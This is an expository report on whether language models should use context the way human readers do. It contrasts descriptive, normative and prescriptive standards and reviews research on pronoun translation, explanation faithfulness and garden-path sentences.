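# Should Language Models Use Context the Way People Do? Human-like Reliance on Context as a Standard of Trust

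## What it means to use context well, and three standards for judging it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by making these predictions one after another. People often give it text to work from, such as a contract, a page of search results, or the earlier part of a conversation. This text is the model's *context*. The model's *stored knowledge* is what it learned in training and can produce without such text. Research papers mostly call this parametric knowledge, because training adjusts numbers called parameters.

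A model's context can contradict its stored knowledge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) uses a very simple example, a factual question that follows the sentence "The capital of France is London". A user might upload a document with that sentence on its second page and ask for the capital of France. The answer "London" would come from the context, and "Paris" from stored knowledge. *Context reliance* is how far the context changes a model's output, and through which words. In this example the word is "London", since replacing it with "Paris" would remove the conflict.

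Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, ran tests of this kind on two small models using NQ-Swap, a collection of questions with passages into which researchers have planted a false answer. Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the rival answer in 88% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 83%. Whether 88% is a good score depends on what the model is for. Kuleshova and colleagues want to catch summaries and answers that depart from their source, so for them the other 12% are failures. A user who wants to know the capital of France would prefer the model to ignore a false passage. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the context they receive, and that researchers have hardly explored when context *should* override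 stored knowledge.

A common answer is that a model should use context as a person would. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, start from this view, tying the trustworthiness of language models to whether they use context in a "human-plausible" way. This makes some sense, because most people who read that sentence about London would take it for a slip or a joke and go on believing the answer is Paris. But people also skim, miss false premises and accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and a model that matched them in every respect would do the same.

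### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive standards

Psychologists who study judgement faced this problem with people long before anyone faced it with machines. *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) recounts how psychologists began in the 1950s to measure judgements and decisions against statistics, probability theory and decision theory. Economists were then using expected-utility theory (choose the option whose possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, add up to the most value) both to describe ideal choice and to predict actual choice. Allais in 1953 and Ellsberg in 1961 described choices that violated the theory, and people at first concluded that it must be wrong for both purposes. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky suggested that the theory could be a correct account of how to choose even if it failed to predict what people actually chose.

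What to tell a real person is a third question, and it got its own name in the 1980s. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, credits the three-way split to independent work by Freeling, by himself, and by Bell, Raiffa and Tversky.

Applied to language models, this distinction gives three standards. A *descriptive standard* measures how closely a model matches what people do with the same text. A *normative standard* measures how closely it matches what the evidence, grammar or logic warrants, regardless of what people do. A *prescriptive standard* sets out how a reader with limited time and memory should proceed to come close to the normative standard.

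In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky give a medical example of how far these can differ. Researchers asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, all survive the treatment and 26 are alive after five years. When these outcomes were presented as numbers of survivors, 37% of participants preferred B, compared with 61% when the same outcomes were presented as numbers of deaths.

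A descriptive theory has to predict that swing. A normative standard rules it out, because counting deaths instead of survivors doesn't change which treatment is better for a given person. The prescriptive problem is what to show an actual patient, and one possibility that Bell and colleagues discuss is to print both counts together. If a language model's answers swung from 37% to 61% with the wording, they would match the human data perfectly but fail the normative standard.

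This is why Baron insists on keeping the standards separate. A researcher who assumes that people are rational and derives the norm from their behaviour will find that people are rational and see nothing to improve. A test that uses people's answers as its answer key has the same problem if anyone treats a high score as proof of correctness, because the test cannot detect errors that people share.

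### Bayes' rule as a normative standard

Sometimes the normative standard is just the right answer. Grammar settles who did what to whom in most sentences, and logic settles whether a conclusion follows. How far to believe a document is a question of degree, and there the usual standard is Bayes' rule. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives it as a proportion: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Write that down for two rival hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and the unknown constant cancels. What remains is the odds form:

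posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

In the example, H₁ is the hypothesis that the capital of France is London, H₂ that it is Paris, and D is the fact that the document contains the sentence. The *prior odds* are how credible London was relative to Paris before anyone opened the document, which is very low. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more likely such a sentence would be to appear in such a document if London were the capital than if Paris were. The *posterior odds* are how credible a reader should find London relative to Paris after reading.

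Most of the difficulty is in estimating the likelihood ratio, which depends on where the document came from. A government gazette rarely gets a capital city wrong, a pub quiz might do so deliberately, and NQ-Swap always does. The result also depends on the question. If the user asks which city *the document* names as the capital, the hypotheses are about the document, and the sentence makes "London" nearly certain.

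Researchers can check whether models follow the rule even without putting numbers on it. A model's stored knowledge of a fact that never changes deserves strong prior odds, while its knowledge of who holds some office deserves weaker ones, because the office may have changed hands since training. A document should therefore shift the model's answer more on changing facts than on fixed ones, other things being equal. Augenstein describes experiments from her group that found the reverse: altered documents shifted models' answers more easily on static facts than on facts that change over time or with one's point of view. Measuring only how often the models followed the document would not have revealed this fault. The experiments date from 2024, and the models are now old.

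The rule applies again with each new piece of text, and the posterior odds from one document become the prior odds for the next. Griffiths notes that this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another, given the hypothesis. Two articles copied from the same press release don't meet this condition.

### Shortcuts, and whose limits they suit

Nobody reads a newspaper by multiplying odds, and telling people to try would be bad advice. Baron points out that using a normative standard as a procedure can be self-defeating, because the time spent calculating may outweigh the benefit of a better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under the strict theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

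Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in 1957 for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. His best-known proposal is *satisficing*, which means going through the options and taking the first one that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. One of those might have paid more, but checking them would have taken more effort.

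Lieder and Griffiths turn this into a definition. Leaving out some conditions, the *resource-rational* shortcut h* for a given brain is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \big( E(\text{value of the result}) - E(\text{cost of the thinking}) \big)$$

where E stands for the expected, or average, amount and H_B is the set of shortcuts that this particular brain can carry out. By this measure a shortcut that sometimes goes wrong can be the best policy available to a reader short of time and memory. (The theory of good-enough processing says something similar about sentences: readers analyse them only as deeply as the task requires.) It does not follow that every shortcut people take is a good one. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are.

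Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's limits change the normative standard itself or only the advice. In the scheme above, they change only the advice. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists note that no human being could check all of their beliefs for consistency, and take this as a reason to think complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beings. A machine with different limits would need different advice on the first view and have a different standard to meet on the second. On either view, a human reader's short memory does not excuse an error by a model that had the whole text available.

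In the formula, the best shortcut depends on H_B and that brain's costs, so a different set of possible procedures, or different costs, may make another shortcut best. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of arithmetic. The axioms are the same for children and adults, but the right way to teach them differs, because prescriptive advice depends on the capabilities "of the organism or machine". Griffiths uses the example of the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that would fit in a short booklet. A computer with a huge lookup table needs at most 20 moves from any position. The human method is excellent for people, but a machine with the table would gain nothing by copying it. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth works under something like human limits, and Griffiths expects such a system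 to end up with some human-like habits.

Language models also have limits, but different ones from people. For instance, Augenstein reports that they are less faithful to long contexts than to short ones. A model may therefore differ from human readers in more than one way. *Superhuman reliance* is use of context that meets the normative standard better than people's use does. *Non-human reliance* is use of context that differs in kind from a person's, and it can be better or worse.

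### What "human-like" can mean, and which human

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" models, which perform as well as people, from "human-like" ones, which resemble people in their uncertainty, spread of answers and errors. For context reliance, it helps to divide "human-like" into three standards. A model can give the *same answers* as people. It can make the *same errors*, on the same cases and in the same direction. It can also have the *same reasons*, meaning that the words that change its output are the ones people would point to.

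A model can easily give the same answer as a person for different reasons. Sarti and colleagues use the example "The pictures of the cat", which should continue with "are" because of the word "pictures". A model might produce "are" for some other reason. Sarti and colleagues' own measure, plausibility, assesses only the reasons, by comparing the words that influenced the model with the words that human annotators marked.

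A score for human-likeness can be hard to interpret when it mixes different senses of "human-like". In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven language models twelve reasoning problems that people often get wrong, ten times each, and graded every response as correct or incorrect and as human-like or not. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored as the most human-like, at 73.3%. But the grading counted correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like, and these made up 69.2% of GPT-4's responses, while typical human mistakes made up 4.2%. GPT-4 was therefore rarely human-like in the sense of making the same errors as people. Most of the seven models' failures were unlike typical human mistakes, and involved either muddled logic or sound reasoning followed by the wrong final answer.

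A human-like standard also has to specify which humans a model should resemble. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer items from nine well-known AI tests, most of them about social, moral or comic judgement, and on average the answers agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time. One item asks whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official label is "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that learned this label would match whoever wrote it rather than the participants' average rating.

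The same person also reads differently on different occasions. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave people sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked who did what. Without another task, participants scored 2.5 percentage points lower on these absurd sentences than on sensible ones. When they also had to solve sums between the words, the gap grew to 6.4 points, apparently because they relied more on what usually happens and less on the grammar. This evidence is weak, because it comes from 14 people and was not tested for significance, but it agrees with earlier work in psycholinguistics. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) shifted in the same direction when given the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% correct. So "reads like a person" might mean reading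 like a hurried person or like a careful one, which are different targets.

An expert is a third candidate standard. Experts have different stored knowledge from laypeople, and so different prior odds. A specialist and a layperson can therefore believe the same document to different degrees and both be right to do so.

Ying and colleagues argue that for judgements with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny, the spread of human responses is the only sensible standard. They also see practical uses for human-like systems in other tasks, partly because people can predict them more easily. But where a correct answer exists, they think copying human errors may do harm.

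For each of the eight cases below, this report compares what people do, what models do and what the evidence warrants. The first case is pronoun translation, where it compares the words that annotators mark as relevant with the words that actually change a model's translation. For garden-path sentences, whose openings lead readers to a wrong first analysis, it compares the meaning that people and models end up with and the meaning that the grammar gives. For sentences and questions that seem to contain a mistake, it compares repairing the mistake, taking it literally and pointing it out. For arguments with believable conclusions, it compares people's and models' judgments of validity with the arguments' actual validity.

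The other four cases involve longer texts, outside sources or further training. One compares how well models remember a long text with how well they predict the time human readers spend on each word. Another presents conflicting reports and compares the sources that people and models believe with the sources that deserve belief. The medical case gives a model a document that contradicts its stored knowledge and compares its response with what a well-informed reader should do. The last compares models before and after training on human approval, to see whether their choices move closer to people's, closer to what the evidence warrants, or neither.

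## Translating pronouns: human annotations as the measure of good context use

French has two words for "they". "Elles" refers to a group of women or of things whose nouns are feminine, and "ils" to any other group, including a mixed one. English has only one word, so a translator working on "Are they at the hotel?" may have to check earlier sentences to find out who "they" are. Pronouns are a good first case because there is usually a right answer, it depends on the context, and most readers can point to the words that determine it.

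The claim that trust depends on human-plausible use of context comes from research on translating pronouns. Sarti and colleagues worked on translation partly because it allows fewer acceptable outputs than, say, storytelling, and partly because translators had already marked the relevant words in some texts. Their method, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), measures whether a model relies on the same context as people do.

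### How PECoRe works

Suppose an earlier sentence mentions two sisters, and a model translates the question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" PECoRe runs the model again without the earlier sentences but holds the French output fixed, so each position has two sets of next-word probabilities, one with the context and one without. If the model generated a new translation instead, it might write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", and the different word order would make a word-by-word comparison impossible.

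The distance between the two sets is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_{ctx} \,\|\, P_{no\text{-}ctx}) = \sum_{y \in V} P_{ctx}(y) \log \frac{P_{ctx}(y)}{P_{no\text{-}ctx}(y)}$$

Here V is the model's vocabulary, and P_ctx(y) and P_no-ctx(y) are the probabilities that y comes next with and without the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Sont-" the model gives "elles" a probability of 90% and "ils" 10% with the context, but 20% and 80% without it. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. At "hôtel" the context makes hardly any difference, so the divergence is close to zero. PECoRe flags a word as context-sensitive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average.

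PECoRe then identifies which earlier words caused the shift. It can do this with gradients, which measure how much the divergence would change if the numbers representing each context word changed very slightly. The words with the largest gradients count as the cues. PECoRe outputs pairs, such as "sisters" and "elles", which Sarti and colleagues compare with the pairs that human annotators marked. They score the match with F1, which combines the share of flagged words that the annotators also marked with the share of marked words that the method found.

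### Right answers that did not need the context

Sarti and colleagues tested three models that translate from English into French: a small and a large version of OpusMT, and mBART-50, which covers 50 languages. They trained the models further, first on text with up to four preceding sentences and then on about 11,000 pronoun examples. One test set, SCAT+, has 250 passages of subtitles in which the French gender of "it" or "they" depends on an earlier sentence. The other, DiscEval-MT, has 400 short handmade examples, some with pronouns and some with ambiguous words. In "Hand me that bow", the word "bow" should be translated as "arc" after a question about shooting and as "ruban" after a question about gift wrapping.

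For each example they checked whether the model produced the right word with the context, and whether it still did so without it. These are the results for OpusMT Large:

| Test set | Right with context | Right only with context | Right either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ (pronouns) | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| DiscEval-MT (pronouns) | 68% | 31% | 37% |
| DiscEval-MT (ambiguous words) | 38% | 10% | 28% |

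The model got 83% of the pronouns right, up from 16% before the extra training, but in 25% of cases it would have produced the right pronoun without the context. Sarti and colleagues found that these answers matched the model's defaults, such as the masculine pronoun or the most common sense of an ambiguous word. On the handmade pronoun examples, more than half of the right answers did not need the context. The other two models had similar results on SCAT+. One got 81% right, 59% because of the context, and the other got 82% right, 55% because of the context.

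Researchers call this being right for the wrong reasons. It matters because a default works only when the correct answer happens to match it. Someone who saw only the 83% would expect the model to handle feminine nouns as well as masculine ones, but it would probably do worse on the feminine ones.

Still, 25% is an upper limit on how often the model was merely lucky. A reader who has just read about two brothers will write "ils" because of the brothers, even if the reader would have guessed "ils" without them. The same could be true of a model, and removing the context can't show whether the model used it or just guessed correctly.

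The models in these 2023 experiments are now outdated, but larger models did not immediately solve the problem. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) compared nine large language models with a small conventional translation model that the researchers had trained on passages with up to five preceding sentences. Most of the large models translated better overall, but all nine were worse at pronouns. From English into German, the small model produced the right pronoun 56.2% of the time and the best large model 35.5%. One large model, TowerInstruct 13B, scored 30.8% with no preceding sentences and 32.2% with five, so the context barely helped it.

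### Mistakes that the context caused

PECoRe needs human annotations only to score its pairs, not to find them. Sarti and colleagues therefore also ran it on ordinary Wikipedia text, where it found errors that nobody had thought to test for. In a report on a sports tournament, mBART-50 changed the score in South Africa's "26-00 win against Zambia" to "26:00". PECoRe traced the colon to the previous sentence, which said the games had kicked off at 10:00.

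Another passage describes a mob of market women forcing the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back". "They" refers to a man and a woman, so French requires "ils", which OpusMT Large produced when it had that sentence alone. With the context, it used the market women as the cue and produced "elles".

A model's own mistakes can also become context. mBART-50 mistranslated "reindeer" as "renards" (foxes), then used "renards" again in the next sentence. When it translated that second sentence without the first, it correctly used "rennes". Repeating a term is normally good practice in translation, but here it spread an error.

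In all these cases the model relied on its context, so it would score well on a measure of how much it did so. PECoRe has the advantage of showing which words were responsible, and a person can see at once that a clock time should not influence a match score.

However, comparison with human annotations has its own weakness, because it can penalize sound choices that annotators didn't mark. PECoRe sometimes flagged the French "you" as context-sensitive because the model had kept to the formal "vous" or informal "toi" of the preceding lines, as a good translator would. The SCAT+ annotations cover only the gender of "it" and "they", so these correct findings counted as errors. Sarti and colleagues give a similar example from English grammar. In "A report about the Impressionists has won", an annotator would mark "report" as the obvious reason for "has". Relying on "A" would also be sound, since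 "A" guarantees a singular noun, but it would lower the model's plausibility score.

### What the translators marked

SCAT+ is a cleaned-up part of SCAT, a collection that Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) present in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* They hired 20 freelance translators and showed them English subtitles, each with two French versions that differed only in the pronoun and with zero to five earlier sentences in each language. The translators picked the correct version and highlighted the words that had helped them decide. If several words would each have been enough, they were told to highlight only the most salient. One passage contains the question "Have we got her report?" and the answer "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." The French for "report" is masculine, so "it" should be "il", but a standard model produced "elle".

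The translators needed context too. They chose the correct pronoun 78.4% of the time with no earlier sentences and 95.9% of the time with five in each language. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 82.5% on the same kind of choice with five earlier sentences. The translators were often confident in wrong answers and agreed with one another on them. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to pick the masculine pronoun, which the models share. So if "human-like" meant making the same errors as people, defaulting to the masculine would count in a model's favour.

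Yin and colleagues then trained translation models on the highlights. These models have attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes to the processing of another. During training, the researchers penalized the model whenever its weights for an ambiguous pronoun strayed from the highlighted words. On 200 handmade pronoun examples, where the model had to prefer the right translation to a wrong one, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. On a much larger set it rose only from 90.0% to 91.1%, and on words with several meanings it did not improve significantly.

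The more interesting test was to hide the highlighted words. This lowered the ordinary model's score from 82.5% to 75.1%, barely below the 76.0% it scored with random words hidden instead. A model that had first learned to translate and then trained on the highlights fell from 86.7% to 55.0%, close to chance. It had come to depend on the words that translators point to, but it had also become fragile, because it did worse with only the useful words hidden than with no context at all (68.7%). A sensible reader who can't find the relevant noun would guess, and would do no worse than without the context.

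SCAT hardly shows how people read. The translators were professionals who had as long as they liked, and they marked words after making a decision. Yin and colleagues also rejected submissions with several wrong answers on examples that their own bilingual colleagues had answered correctly, and submissions with irrelevant highlights that none of those colleagues had chosen. Sarti and colleagues then kept only examples with a usable cue in an earlier sentence, which they checked by hand. The remaining annotations record considered judgements about which words *ought* to decide the pronoun. They don't record which sentences people skipped or which irrelevant words caught their eye.

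Yin and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that choosing between two finished translations differs from translating. Their translators relied mostly on the French side, where the gender is visible, while the models gained more from attention to the English. Yin and colleagues suggest tracking translators' eye movements as a next step. Eye-tracking would give a standard that better describes how people translate, but it isn't obvious that anyone should want a translation model to meet it.

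"Human-plausible" is partly a normative standard. Translators most often highlighted the noun that the pronoun refers to, and in French that noun determines which pronoun is correct. Training on the highlights helped because they were mostly correct.

The translators' highlights are still an imperfect guide to the norm. Two translators who saw the same passage agreed on the answer 91% of the time, but the average F1 between their highlights was 0.52. Yin and colleagues consider that high. Still, a qualified translator would score about 0.52 against a colleague, so a model with a similar score may have nothing wrong with it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more generally to scoring a model's explanation against a single human one, since people can have different and equally valid explanations for the same decision.

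### Changing the cue instead of asking people

Researchers can test whether a model responds to the right evidence by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, without needing annotators to highlight anything. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of sentences such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The Italian for "the librarian" should be "la bibliotecaria" with "she" and "il bibliotecario" with "he". A model gets credit only if it translates both correctly.

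Scoring by pairs is far stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model that ignored the pronoun could get half of the sentences right by default but would get none of the pairs right. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, scored 48.9% on single sentences and 13.1% on pairs. TowerInstruct, which had extra training for translation, scored 58.6% and 36.7%.

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November, covers newer models and four languages. The best of these models, TowerPlus, got between 64.3% (Italian) and 87.0% (Spanish) of pairs right. When "they" replaced "he" or "she", so that the sentence gave no clue to gender, TowerPlus chose the masculine between 89.1% and 92.8% of the time, the strongest masculine default of any model in the study.

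The model with the strongest default was also the best at following the cue. This is possible because the default works like prior odds, which clear evidence can outweigh. That doesn't make this default justified. The masculine is a grammatical convention for people of unknown gender, but it is a poor guess about housekeepers. Manna and colleagues also switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) that responded most to the pronoun. The feminine translations got much worse and the masculine ones hardly changed, which suggests that the models default to the masculine and need the cue to produce the feminine.

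These open models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, but the problem also occurs in larger models. In July 2026 the researchers had ChatGPT translate a sentence about a housekeeper who "helped clean the room", once with "he" and once with "she", and it used the feminine "la governante" both times.

A model should ideally choose the pronoun that the grammar and the earlier sentences justify. A careful translator comes close to doing this, so "use context as a careful translator would" is decent advice for a developer. But developers have no reason to copy translators' mistakes, such as defaulting to the masculine.

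### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

PECoRe's score depends on whether it correctly traces which words the model used, and human marks cannot check this. An explanation of a model's output is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Sarti and colleagues note that one does not imply the other. If PECoRe identifies "sisters" as a word the model relied on, that explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the tracing worked. A low score is also ambiguous, because either the model used words that people would not have marked or PECoRe picked out the wrong ones.

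To test tracing methods, researchers need cases where they already know the source of the answer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built such cases from false documents. One places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have got it from the document, so a good method should highlight the document. Across four methods and five language models, accuracy fell as the documents grew longer. When there were two documents, their order biased every method. Gradient-based highlighting, which is widely used, was of little value. This result casts doubt on PECoRe's tracing step, which also uses gradients, but does not refute it, because PECoRe applies them to the difference the context makes.

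Tracing an answer to its source is easy when the document is false, because the answer can have only one source. More often, a document repeats something the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on one set of cybersecurity texts and then gave them questions with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts not used in training. They tested whether four tracing methods could identify the passages from the training texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods mostly work by removing a passage and checking whether the output changes, but the model can still use what it learned from that passage in training, so a passage that fully supports the answer can look irrelevant. This is the same problem as that of the two brothers, in much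 larger models.

Most users ask the model why it gave an answer instead of using a tracing method. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such self-explanations are highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, with no special access to what went on inside it. They cite experiments in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong, and warn that this can make errors harder to notice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

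*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. Compared with earlier ratings made without any argument, arguments in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on another. Arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points. Surprisingly, arguments in favour of right answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points, perhaps because arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious.

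GPT-4o wrote these arguments on request, for both sides, so they were not accounts of its own decisions. But they still moved people towards wrong answers, even though the questions were about everyday life, which nearly everyone knows well. Readers would be even less able to challenge a convincing explanation of an unfamiliar subject. A developer who selects models whose explanations people approve of may therefore get more convincing arguments without any change in how the models use context. Yin and colleagues had some protection against this problem because they hid the highlighted words and saw the translations change.

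Later work applies the same distinction to larger systems. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) extends PECoRe to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such systems often add citations by having a separate program search for a passage that supports the finished answer, which may not be the passage the model used. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the prompt may affect the answer only through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these intermediate steps, which earlier methods ignored. *Tokengeist* (2026) does something similar for long conversations in which a model acts as an agent. In these conversations, a method may correctly trace an answer to the model's own summary from a few turns earlier but miss the document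 it summarised, which a user needs in order to check the answer.

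## Garden-path sentences: when human readers keep the wrong meaning

The translators who marked words for SCAT could take as long as they liked and reread any line. Most people read faster than that, and garden-path sentences mislead them. These sentences are grammatical, but a later word rules out the analysis that the opening suggested. Psychologists find them useful because they can ask readers afterwards what happened in the sentence and compare the answers with the meaning the grammar supports.

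A common example is "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, describe the steps in reading it. "Dressed" can take an object, or it can stand alone and mean that Anna dressed herself. Readers prefer to treat "the baby" as the object, so they first understand that Anna is dressing the baby. But "played" needs a subject and no other word is available, so readers have to make "the baby" its subject instead. That leaves "dressed" without an object, so they must finally reinterpret it as "dressed herself".

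The first analysis is a sensible guess, because people often dress babies and a writer who meant something else would normally put a comma after "dressed". But a reader who stops revising that analysis as soon as "played" has a subject will correctly believe that the baby played in the crib, and will also believe that Anna dressed the baby, which the grammar does not support.

### How often the wrong meaning survives

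Most researchers used to assume that readers either repaired a garden-path sentence completely or failed to understand it. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested whether readers might repair it only partly. They showed students sentences like "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?", scoring "no" as correct. In one experiment, 36 students saw the words one at a time, each for 150 milliseconds plus 20 milliseconds per letter. In another, 36 different students saw the whole sentence and read it at a normal pace, but were told not to reread it.

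In some sentences the deer "paced in the zoo", where Bill is unlikely to be hunting it. Others had no garden path, because they gave Bill something else to hunt. These are the shares of wrong "yes" answers:

| Sentence | Word by word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods | 47.6% | 36.1% |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods | 26.2% | 13.5% |

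Readers also gave more wrong answers when they had more time to commit to the wrong analysis. With the whole sentence on the screen, lengthening "the deer" to "the deer that was brown and graceful" in the garden-path sentences raised the error rate from 19.9% to 37.5%. The students did not seem to be guessing. For sentences in which the deer ran into the woods, their confidence averaged about 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 4, whether their answers were right or wrong.

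However, readers could answer "yes" without misreading the sentence. If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, he is probably hunting the deer. The pheasant sentences don't fully rule this out, because readers are less likely to guess the deer when another quarry is named. Christianson and colleagues therefore ran more experiments. They reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), added commas, and used verbs like "dress", which describe something people do to themselves when there is no object. Clause order and commas both affected how often people kept the wrong meaning, even though the sentences contained the same information, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

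The question might also suggest the wrong meaning to people again. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) describes an experiment, then still in progress, that avoided this by asking people to recall the sentence instead. After sentences like "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people recalled the sentence as saying that Mary bathed the baby.

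People make similar mistakes with sentences that have no garden path. In a 2003 experiment by Ferreira, students heard simple passives like "The dog was bitten by the man" and had to say who did the biting. A large proportion got it wrong, although they were under little time pressure. They had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", a much rarer construction. Ferreira and Patson think that English speakers use a shortcut, taking the first noun as the one who acts and the next as the one affected. In the passive example, this shortcut also gives the more believable answer. But Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) note that some later work attributes the errors to the task, because the question may lead people to search their memory of the sentence in a way that produces the mistake.

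### Good-enough processing and the evidence against it

Ferreira and her colleagues proposed the theory of good-enough processing in 2002. They argued that a listener usually needs only to give a sensible reply, or to nod politely at the right moment, and rarely has to prove that they understood every detail. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, divides the theory into three claims:

- Readers leave ambiguities unresolved. After "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars", they may never decide who has the binoculars.
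- They use shortcuts instead of a full grammatical analysis, as Ferreira's students seemed to do with passives.
- They analyse a sentence deeply only if the task requires it.

The theory is famous, but few researchers have tested it directly. By November 2022, 531 works had cited the 2002 paper, and Frances found only 21 that tested any of the three claims on healthy adults. Most of the others mentioned the theory in passing or used it to explain their results afterwards. The 21 tests gave mixed support.

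One result in the theory's favour comes from sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated". Either woman could have scratched herself. If readers tried to decide which one did, this sentence should take longer to read than one about the *son* of the princess, where "herself" or "himself" settles the question, but people read the ambiguous version faster. However, other researchers later reanalysed the data with computational models and concluded that readers rarely, if ever, left the question open, and that this did not explain most of their wrong answers.

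A Czech experiment that Frances reviews raises a different problem. Garden-path sentences led to more wrong answers about the first analysis, as expected, but also about meanings that no stage of the reading would have suggested. The sentences may just be hard, and confused readers make all sorts of mistakes. Frances thinks the result could still show that people accept several meanings at once, but agrees that it isn't evidence that the first one in particular survives.

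Readers may also repair the grammar but still keep their first interpretation. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, tracked people's eyes as they read a sentence that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried" and then said she gave "himself" about five days to reply. Readers slowed down at "himself". They could notice the mismatch only if they had made David's mother the subject, so they must have done at least that part of the repair. Another passage began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on". When the next sentence had Frank "drying himself off", readers slowed down again, apparently because they still thought Frank had dried the truck. Schlueter, Parker and Lau (2019), in *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely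 Leads to Misinterpretation*, describe this as a failure to suppress the first interpretation.

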